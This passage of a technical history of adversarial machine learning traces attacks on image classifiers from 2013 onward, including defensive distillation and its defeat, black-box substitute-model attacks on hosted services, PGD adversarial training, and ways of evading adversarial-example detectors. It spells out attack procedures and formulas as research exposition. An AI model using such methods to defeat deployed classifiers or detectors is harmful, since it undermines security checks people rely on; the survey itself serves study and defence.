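Many papers credit Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery, and Salvatore and colleagues still did so in 2026. ICLR, the conference where the paper appeared, made it runner-up for its Test of Time award in 2024 and said it had helped create the field of adversarial attacks and defences.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field started in 2014. Their timeline of evasion attacks begins in 2004 with work on spam filters. They also note that the 2013 Cagliari paper already included gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers and attacks transferred from a surrogate model. That paper came out in September, and Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs on 21 December. Biggio and Roli date papers by formal publication, which puts the Szegedy paper in 2014 and makes the gap look longer than it was.

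Biggio and colleagues have a strong claim to the gradient-based evasion attack. Spam researchers also knew long before 2014 that an attacker can use a linear classifier's weights to defeat it, and Biggio and Roli see a forerunner of adversarial training in the filter that Dalvi and colleagues retrained against simulated spammers. But none of this earlier work showed that leading image classifiers fail on changes people can barely see, or that one altered picture can fool deep networks with different designs. The digits that Biggio and colleagues altered were visibly different from the originals. It seems fair to credit Szegedy and colleagues with the findings about deep networks. Biggio and Roli describe the two 2013 papers as parallel discoveries, and Paiton and colleagues cite them side by side.

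The two communities were slow to learn of each other's work. The Carnegie Mellon slides, from November 2014, include a suggestion to try the attack on a support vector machine, which the Cagliari group had done more than a year earlier.

### From evading detectors to matching human vision

Security researchers had asked whether an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector, but researchers now also asked why a network's answer changes when a person sees no difference. According to the Carnegie Mellon slides, the network's internal features must be very different from those of human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing only from where visitors usually stand. Attacks were useful for finding such failures, but researchers no longer had to assume an attacker with a motive.

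This changed what the perturbation budget meant. In the PDF experiment, it limited the number of keywords the attacker could add. Goodfellow and colleagues justified an ℓ∞ budget by the precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore such differences too. Their MNIST budget of 0.25 was much larger, at about 64 levels out of 255. They defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. In practice, the budget was meant to cover changes that shouldn't alter a person's answer, regardless of how much effort they took the attacker.

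Images were also much easier to work with than malware, because an image is still valid after its pixels are changed, while altered malware has to keep running. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were small and free to use, FGSM took a few lines of code, and a single limit on pixel changes, ε, let researchers compare defences from different laboratories. Accuracy on these datasets under a fixed ε became the usual test of a defence, even in papers that presented the problem as one of security.

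## 2015 to 2017: Papernot's attacks, defensive distillation and how it was broken

In 2015 security researchers around Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel at Pennsylvania State University published *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The paper classified attackers on deep networks by goal and knowledge, much as the Cagliari group had done for spam filters. The goals range from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign a particular image to a particular wrong class. The strongest attacker has the training data and the trained network, and the weakest has only a collection of past inputs and outputs. Between them is the black-box attacker, who can choose inputs and observe the network's outputs. The paper compared this to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which a codebreaker picks messages and studies how the cipher encrypts them.

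### The saliency-map attack

FGSM changes every pixel a little. Papernot and colleagues wanted an attack that changes as few input features as possible, by as much as necessary. They expected this to help with malware, which is harder to alter than an image.

The attack uses the gradient of each class score instead of the gradient of the loss. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and ten classes, that is 7,840 numbers, one for the effect of each pixel on each score. If the attacker wants the network to choose class t, a useful pixel raises the score Fₜ and lowers the total of the other nine scores. The pixel's saliency is the product of these two effects:

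saliency of pixel i = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summing over all j ≠ t

The saliency is zero if the pixel lowers Fₜ or raises the other scores. Very few pixels pass both tests alone, so the attack looks for pairs. Suppose one pixel changes the target score at a rate of 5 and the other scores at a rate of 0.1, while a second pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6. Neither passes both tests, but together they have rates of 4.5 and −5.9, which gives a saliency of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full intensity, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the network outputs class t or 112 pixels have changed.

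Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 digits, targeting each of the nine wrong digits. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 32 pixels on average, or 4.02% of the image. The changes look like speckles, so the researchers asked 349 people online to read original and altered digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of altered digits with up to 112 changed pixels and 71% of those with more.

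### Defensive distillation

Distillation is a method for compressing networks in which a large network labels the training data and a smaller one learns from those labels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapts the method, using two networks of the same size, to make the second one harder to attack.

The defence relies on the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns a network's raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. For logits z and a temperature T, the probability of class i is:

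pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Networks normally use T = 1, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 37.9%, 32.6% and 29.5% at T = 20. Defensive distillation then has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run every training image through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These soft labels might rate a badly written 7 as 60% a "7" and 40% a "1".
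3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, with the soft labels in place of the original ones and the temperature still at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped soft labels would keep the network from overfitting its training data, so that its output would change more gradually around each image. They also showed that raising T shrinks the gradients of the probabilities if the logits stay the same. They believed the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after step 4, but said the idea needed further formal analysis.

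They tested the defence with the saliency-map attack, using 100 images from each dataset and nine targets per image. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% corresponds to 4 successes in 900 attempts. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the undefended networks' accuracy. The researchers also reported that gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation.

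They wrote that distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They thought existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence. But they had tested only one attack and acknowledged that others might succeed. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

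### How a gradient vanishes while the boundary stays put

In step 3, the softmax divides the second network's logits by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. In step 4, the division stops but the logits stay large.

Take a made-up network that distinguishes 3s from 8s, and an attacker who can change one pixel by an amount x. Without distillation, the logits are 3 − 5x for "3" and 5x for "8". After distillation at T = 100, they are 300 − 500x and 500x. In both networks the logits are equal at x = 0.3, so the attacker needs the same change to cross the boundary. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss, however, are very different:

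| x | Label | Probability of "3", ordinary | Gradient, ordinary | Probability of "3", distilled | Gradient, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.47 | Almost exactly 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁸ |
| 0.29 | 3 | 52.5% | 4.75 | 99.995% | 0.045 |
| 0.31 | 8 | 47.5% | 5.25 | 0.005% | 1,000 |

Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the distilled network's gradient at x = 0 would round to zero. Croce and Hein later found the same kind of error in a published model. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradient of 0.47 without changing any label.

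Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, found this effect in real networks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they added up the absolute values of the logits for MNIST digits. The total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on defensive distillation, in July 2016, was a repaired version of the saliency-map attack. Papernot and colleagues had designed the original to use logits because the softmax made the derivatives too extreme. But they told Carlini and Wagner that they had tested distillation using the softmax probabilities, whose gradients vanish.

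The logit version also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason. It treats changes to all logits as equally important, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack loses a useful pixel even though that class would still have a probability of practically zero, and larger logits make this problem worse.

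Carlini and Wagner used the probabilities but divided the logits by T first, and they simplified how the attack chooses pixels. Against distilled networks, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST digits and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but there was no sign that it helped.

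A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three stronger attacks, which don't require knowing T. The ℓ2 version looks for the change δ that minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the logits and t for the target class. As in the L-BFGS attack, the sum combines the size of the change with a loss. The loss is now f, which measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two are equal, and a larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ. Since f uses the logits directly, the softmax can't flatten it. In the example above, f falls at a constant rate of 1,000 until x reaches 0.3.

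The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that produces the target label. It keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 by searching over w and setting each value to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range.

The other two attacks minimise the number of changed pixels and the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average changes were:

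| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes their attacks needed, but the ℓ∞ change was still only 0.023, or about 6 levels out of 255. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the change that Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed was unrelated to temperature (a correlation of −0.05).

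With the new loss, even the L-BFGS attack from 2013 worked on distilled networks. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why. In their July paper, they had urged designers to find out why an attack fails before trusting a defence, since the reason may be superficial. Many later defences failed in the same way as distillation.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high κ, so that it misclassified the altered images by a wide margin, and then tried those images on another network. Nearly all the images transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, while 100% transfer to a distilled network required κ = 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence show that such high-confidence examples do not transfer to it.

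### Attacking a hosted model through a copy

Black-box attackers can use transfer too. Biggio and colleagues had trained their surrogates in 2013 on files similar to the detector's training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only about a hundred images to start with and generated the rest:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
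2. Send them to the target model and record the labels it returns.
3. Train a substitute model on these labels.
4. Make a new version of each image by moving every pixel by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for that image's label. Add the new images to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Run a white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute and send the altered images to the target.

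Step 4 explores the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest to find the target's decision boundaries. Generating images with random noise didn't work. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The researchers reduced the six-round total to 2,000 queries by generating new images from only a random sample in later rounds.

They tested the attack on three commercial services that trained models on customers' data and answered queries online. The results below are for MNIST digits altered with FGSM at ε = 0.3:

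| Service | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Type of substitute | Rounds of step 4 | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network | 6 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression | 3 | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression | 3 | 88.94% |

The Amazon and Google attacks each took 800 queries. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. The one for MetaMind labelled 81.20% of test digits correctly. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute labelled only 67.00% correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits.

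The three services were real products, and the researchers couldn't see how the models worked inside. But the researchers had set up the target models themselves by uploading MNIST to their own accounts and having each service train a digit classifier. No customer relied on these classifiers, and an altered digit didn't have to get past any other filters or human reviewers.

The results also make the attack look a little stronger than it was. The budget of 0.3 let it change each pixel by about 76 levels out of 255, and the misclassification rates include digits that the models would have got wrong anyway, which could account for up to 8 percentage points at Amazon and Google. Still, the tests are good evidence that keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection if an attacker can query it freely, though they don't show how well the attack would work against a complete product.

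In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared adversarial examples to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Websites guard against this by checking what users enter, and the researchers called for production machine learning systems to validate their inputs too.

Papernot and colleagues also tried the substitute attack on their own defence. Direct FGSM attacks on a distilled network failed, but FGSM attacks computed on a substitute succeeded at every temperature they tried. The substitute was trained on the distilled network's labels but did not have its tiny gradients. The distilled network had appeared robust because of gradient masking, which had also made neural networks look robust in the 2013 PDF experiment.

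Adversarial training worked better when the changes to the training images were large enough. After training with FGSM at ε = 0.15, a network misclassified 10.12% of digits in a direct attack at ε = 0.3 but 38.54% in an attack through a substitute, which suggests gradient masking. After training at ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against larger changes was more promising, although these tests used only the one-step FGSM.

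### CleverHans and Papernot's later position

In 2016 Papernot, Goodfellow and others released CleverHans, a software library with standard versions of the main attacks. Papernot, Faghri, Carlini and colleagues (2016) documented a later version in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

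A standard library makes results easier to compare. In *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), researchers used CleverHans to fool networks that identify which camera took a photograph. They noted that without a shared implementation of attacks, a good score could mean either a robust network or a badly written attack. Goodfellow went further and told developers that testing with CleverHans could assure them that their model was robust to the best known attacks. That was too optimistic, because defensive distillation had withstood the standard attacks of its time, yet Carlini and Wagner broke it by working out why those attacks failed.

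By May 2017 Papernot no longer thought distillation could avoid an arms race. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attacks using substitute models or optimisation could evade it, and wrote that most defences, if not all, fail to adapt to new attacks. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network processes each training image 20 times with randomly chosen units switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network learns from the correct labels and these uncertainty scores, and can assign suspicious inputs to an extra "outlier" class.

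On MNIST, the new version of defensive distillation reduced accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%. It correctly labelled or flagged a large share of digits altered by FGSM or the saliency-map attack when the ℓ2 change was below 4, but an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it at some settings. This time Papernot and McDaniel checked for gradient masking, and found that direct and transferred attacks succeeded at similar rates. That is encouraging, but they called their evaluation preliminary.

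In 2019 Papernot, Carlini and Mądry published a guide to testing defences with other colleagues. They wrote that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. Papernot's laboratory, also called CleverHans, later turned to language models. *LLM Censorship* (2023) discusses whether restricting what these models produce is a machine-learning challenge or a computer security problem.

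## 2017 to 2019: Madry and training against the worst case

Defensive distillation stopped the attacks its designers tried but failed against later ones. In June 2017, Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT instead began by defining everything a robust network would have to withstand, and then trained networks to withstand it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) drew this idea from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up in the worst permitted case and goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

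Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Their version minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all changes of up to 8 levels per colour value. The inner maximisation problem is an attack on a network with fixed weights. The outer minimisation problem is to find weights for which even the best attack does little harm. Earlier work fits the same formula. FGSM, for example, is a one-step attempt at the inner problem.

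The formula also defines success as a worst-case loss low enough that no permitted change to a picture can make the network misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) is low enough, because the network then gives the correct class a probability above 50% after any permitted change. But finding the true maximum loss is generally infeasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack and lost this guarantee.

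### PGD on two pixels

The attack they chose was PGD, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already used in 2016 as a multi-step version of FGSM. Each step computes:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

Take a made-up picture with two pixels, both at 0.50, and a budget of ε = 0.10. Let u and v be the changes to the first and second pixels, and suppose the logit of the correct class exceeds that of the only other class by:

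lead = 0.5 − 4u − v + 50uv

The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−lead)), and the label changes when it passes 0.69. Raising the first pixel increases the loss as long as v is below 0.08. Raising the second increases it only as long as u is below 0.02. With α = 0.04, PGD runs as follows:

| Step | Gradient signs | Pixels before projection | Pixels after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
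| Start | | | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | +, + | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2 | +, − | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | +, − | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.60, 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 4 | +, − | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 5 | +, − | 0.64, 0.38 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.85 |

The label changes at step 3. FGSM would have raised both pixels by the full 0.10 in one step, to 0.60, where the loss is again 0.47.

PGD can also fail by getting stuck. A run that starts from 0.42 and 0.59 ends at 0.40 and 0.60, where the loss is only 0.55 but every small permitted move lowers it. Mądry and colleagues therefore started PGD from a random point within the budget, and in their hardest MNIST tests they restarted it 20 times per picture.

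If real networks had many such dead ends, PGD would be a poor guide to the worst case. The researchers tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points, but they reached very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

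This evidence is weaker than the number of restarts suggests. All the runs used the same method, so they would probably also agree on a network with masked gradients, because they would all get stuck. Other people's attacks were therefore a better test.

### Training on the attack's output

PGD adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget.
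3. Run PGD on it against the current weights, for 7 steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 or 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

Step 4 treats the altered picture as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which picture is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ truly maximises it. The gradient of the loss at x + δ then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

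The strength of the attack in step 3 matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples instead, it correctly labelled 95.1% of FGSM-altered test pictures and 90.3% of clean ones, but its accuracy on PGD-altered pictures was 0.0%. The network had learned to recognise only the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces.

Training with PGD gave these results:

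| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 (about 76 levels) | 8 levels |
| Ordinary training, clean accuracy | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training, accuracy under PGD | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| PGD training, clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| PGD training, accuracy under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD training, lowest accuracy under PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet with layers ten times as wide as in the standard design. The extra width mainly improved clean accuracy. The standard-width network reached 79.4% on clean pictures and 43.7% under PGD. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to read digits in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every picture. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust network has to keep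 its decision boundary outside a box around each picture, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone.

### The public challenges

Mądry's group then invited other researchers to attack its networks. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), it published the training code and the network design but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test pictures, and the organisers checked that each change was within the budget and measured the network's accuracy. The best of these black-box attacks reduced accuracy on MNIST to 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, nobody beat the organisers' own entry, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%.

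The group released the weights in late 2017 and opened a second round for white-box attacks. On MNIST, the organisers' best PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Entrants lowered this to 88.00% by August 2021, and the challenge closed the following year. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.71% by August 2018, and Croce and Hein lowered it to 44.04% with AutoAttack in 2020, a total drop of three percentage points in three years. In the same tests, accuracy fell by more than 30 points for 8 of 49 defended models.

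One reason the defence held up is that it leaves gradients usable. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell as attacks got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Attacks transferred from a separately trained copy were much weaker than direct ones, leaving 64.2%, whereas distilled networks had resisted direct attacks and failed against transferred ones. Croce and Hein also found gradient attacks more effective on CIFAR-10, where their best one left 44.28% and Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, left 53.10%. On MNIST, Square Attack was the stronger, leaving 88.56% against 90.57% for the best gradient attack, a possible sign of mild gradient masking.

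Mądry and colleagues had also tested their networks more thoroughly than most, using several losses (including Carlini and Wagner's), random restarts and transferred attacks. They also claimed less, calling the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and their measurement of partial robustness held up.

### Outside the training budget

The defence protects against changes within the budget used in training. When the researchers allowed larger ℓ∞ changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined gradually, but on MNIST it dropped sharply just past 0.3. They found that the first layer of the MNIST network had learned to apply a threshold to pixels. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a threshold can erase a change of 0.3, but it may let a slightly larger one through at full strength. Thresholding also helps explain why the defence worked so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where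 colours between the extremes carry information.

Despite careful tests, the first version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* overestimated the MNIST network's robustness to ℓ2 attacks, which the network had not been trained to resist. It reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. A later version corrected this. PGD had failed to find ℓ2 adversarial examples, probably because the network's thresholds masked the gradient. An attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was much more fragile, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

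### What the defence costs

PGD training is slow because each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary training step. The seven attack steps used on CIFAR-10, plus the weight update, therefore take about eight times the computation of ordinary training. With the 40 steps used on MNIST, training takes about 41 times the computation.

Robust networks probably also need more training data, as Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, including Mądry, argued in 2018. On ordinary pictures, small errors in a network's many weights largely cancel out, but an attacker can exploit them all at once, so training has to set the weights more precisely. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two most robust CIFAR-10 models, both trained with additional data, kept 59.53% and 56.03% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network. The extra data may not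 account for the whole difference.

For a product, the most important drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%. A company using such a model would see more errors on ordinary inputs, however rarely anyone attacked it.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, from the same group, argued that robustness and accuracy can be inherently at odds. In a made-up example, each input has one strong pixel, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 400 faint pixels, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the faint pixels removes most of the noise and gives the right label 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the average's link to the label,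 which cuts accuracy to 2.3%. The same attacker can't flip the strong pixel, so a robust classifier has to rely on that pixel and is only 90% accurate.

It is less clear whether real pictures force this choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe other problems for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Researchers also choose the ℓ∞ budget on the assumption that people can still read the altered pictures, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust ought to be possible on CIFAR-10, though nobody had found one by training on the available data.

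### Features or bugs?

Ilyas and colleagues, who include Tsipras and Mądry, turned the trade-off into an explanation of adversarial examples. They call any function f that turns a picture into a number a feature. With labels y of +1 and −1, and features scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

- **Useful:** the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- **Robustly useful:** the average is still above zero after an attacker has made y × f(x + δ) as low as the budget allows.

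In the example above, the strong pixel's score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under attack. The score for the average of the faint pixels falls from 0.89 to −0.89, so that average is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour the strong pixel. On this view, a network is vulnerable because it has learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice, and an attack reverses those patterns.

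To test this, they built a training set in which every label looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, pick a wrong class and make a small change, of at most 0.5 in ℓ2, that leads the classifier to choose that class.
3. Relabel the picture with the wrong class. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

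If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. When the wrong classes were random, it labelled 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. In a harder version, the wrong class depended on the true one, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". Anything the network learned from the visible dog would then push it towards wrong answers in the test, but it scored 43.7%.

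In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn the same fragile features. Among five network designs, transferred attacks most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

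The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to check these claims. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the mislabelling experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The researchers disagreed mostly about how to interpret the result.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set, so the 63.3% partly reflects leakage. After training on the harder version, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is more convincing.

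Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without adversarial changes. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about what the first network had learned, as in distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed that features are passed on in this way, and that a new network couldn't learn to classify real pictures from features that were useless on them.

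*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented adversarial examples that the theory does not cover. Nakkiran modified PGD so that each step pushed the target network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. The attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. The examples also contained almost nothing that a new network could use. Repeating the harder mislabelling experiment with them gave an accuracy of 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard PGD under the same ℓ∞ budget.

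He also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But the trained network had fit the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test picture.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples are features. They had argued that fixing bugs won't be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help the network on ordinary pictures. Nobody refuted that narrower claim in the exchange, and it fits the fact that PGD training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

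Later papers have questioned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses Nakkiran's distinction to separate attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

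## 2017 to 2026: published defences and the attacks that broke them

PGD training lost only a few percentage points to years of attacks, but most other defences did much worse. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defences and found 30 of them weaker than their papers had reported, with many no better than having no defence. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

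### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

By 2017, several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, first with an attack not designed to fool the detector and then with attacks that were.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than expected even against the attack that was not designed to evade them. One, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with FGSM or the saliency-map attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered pictures. Another detector looked for unusual patterns of pixels. It worked on MNIST only because the pixels around the edge of each picture are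 almost always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures.

To fool a classifier and its detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one network. Suppose the classifier has ten class scores, and the detector outputs a number D that is positive when it judges a picture adversarial. The merged network has an eleventh class, "adversarial", with this score:

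(D + 1) × the highest of the ten class scores

If the highest class score is 8 and D is 0.5, the eleventh score is 12, so the merged network classifies the picture as adversarial. If D is −0.25, the eleventh score is 6 and the picture passes. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on the merged network, aiming for one of the original ten classes. Against one detector on MNIST, this attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.31.

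The same trick failed against a detector that runs the classifier 30 times, switching off different units at random, and flags pictures on which the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so it would have seemed to work if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner then took several fixed copies of the randomised network and added up their losses, so that the attack had to fool all the copies at once. This succeeded 98% of the time. The detector made the change needed on CIFAR-10 about five times larger, but people still couldn't see it.

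### Three kinds of gradient masking

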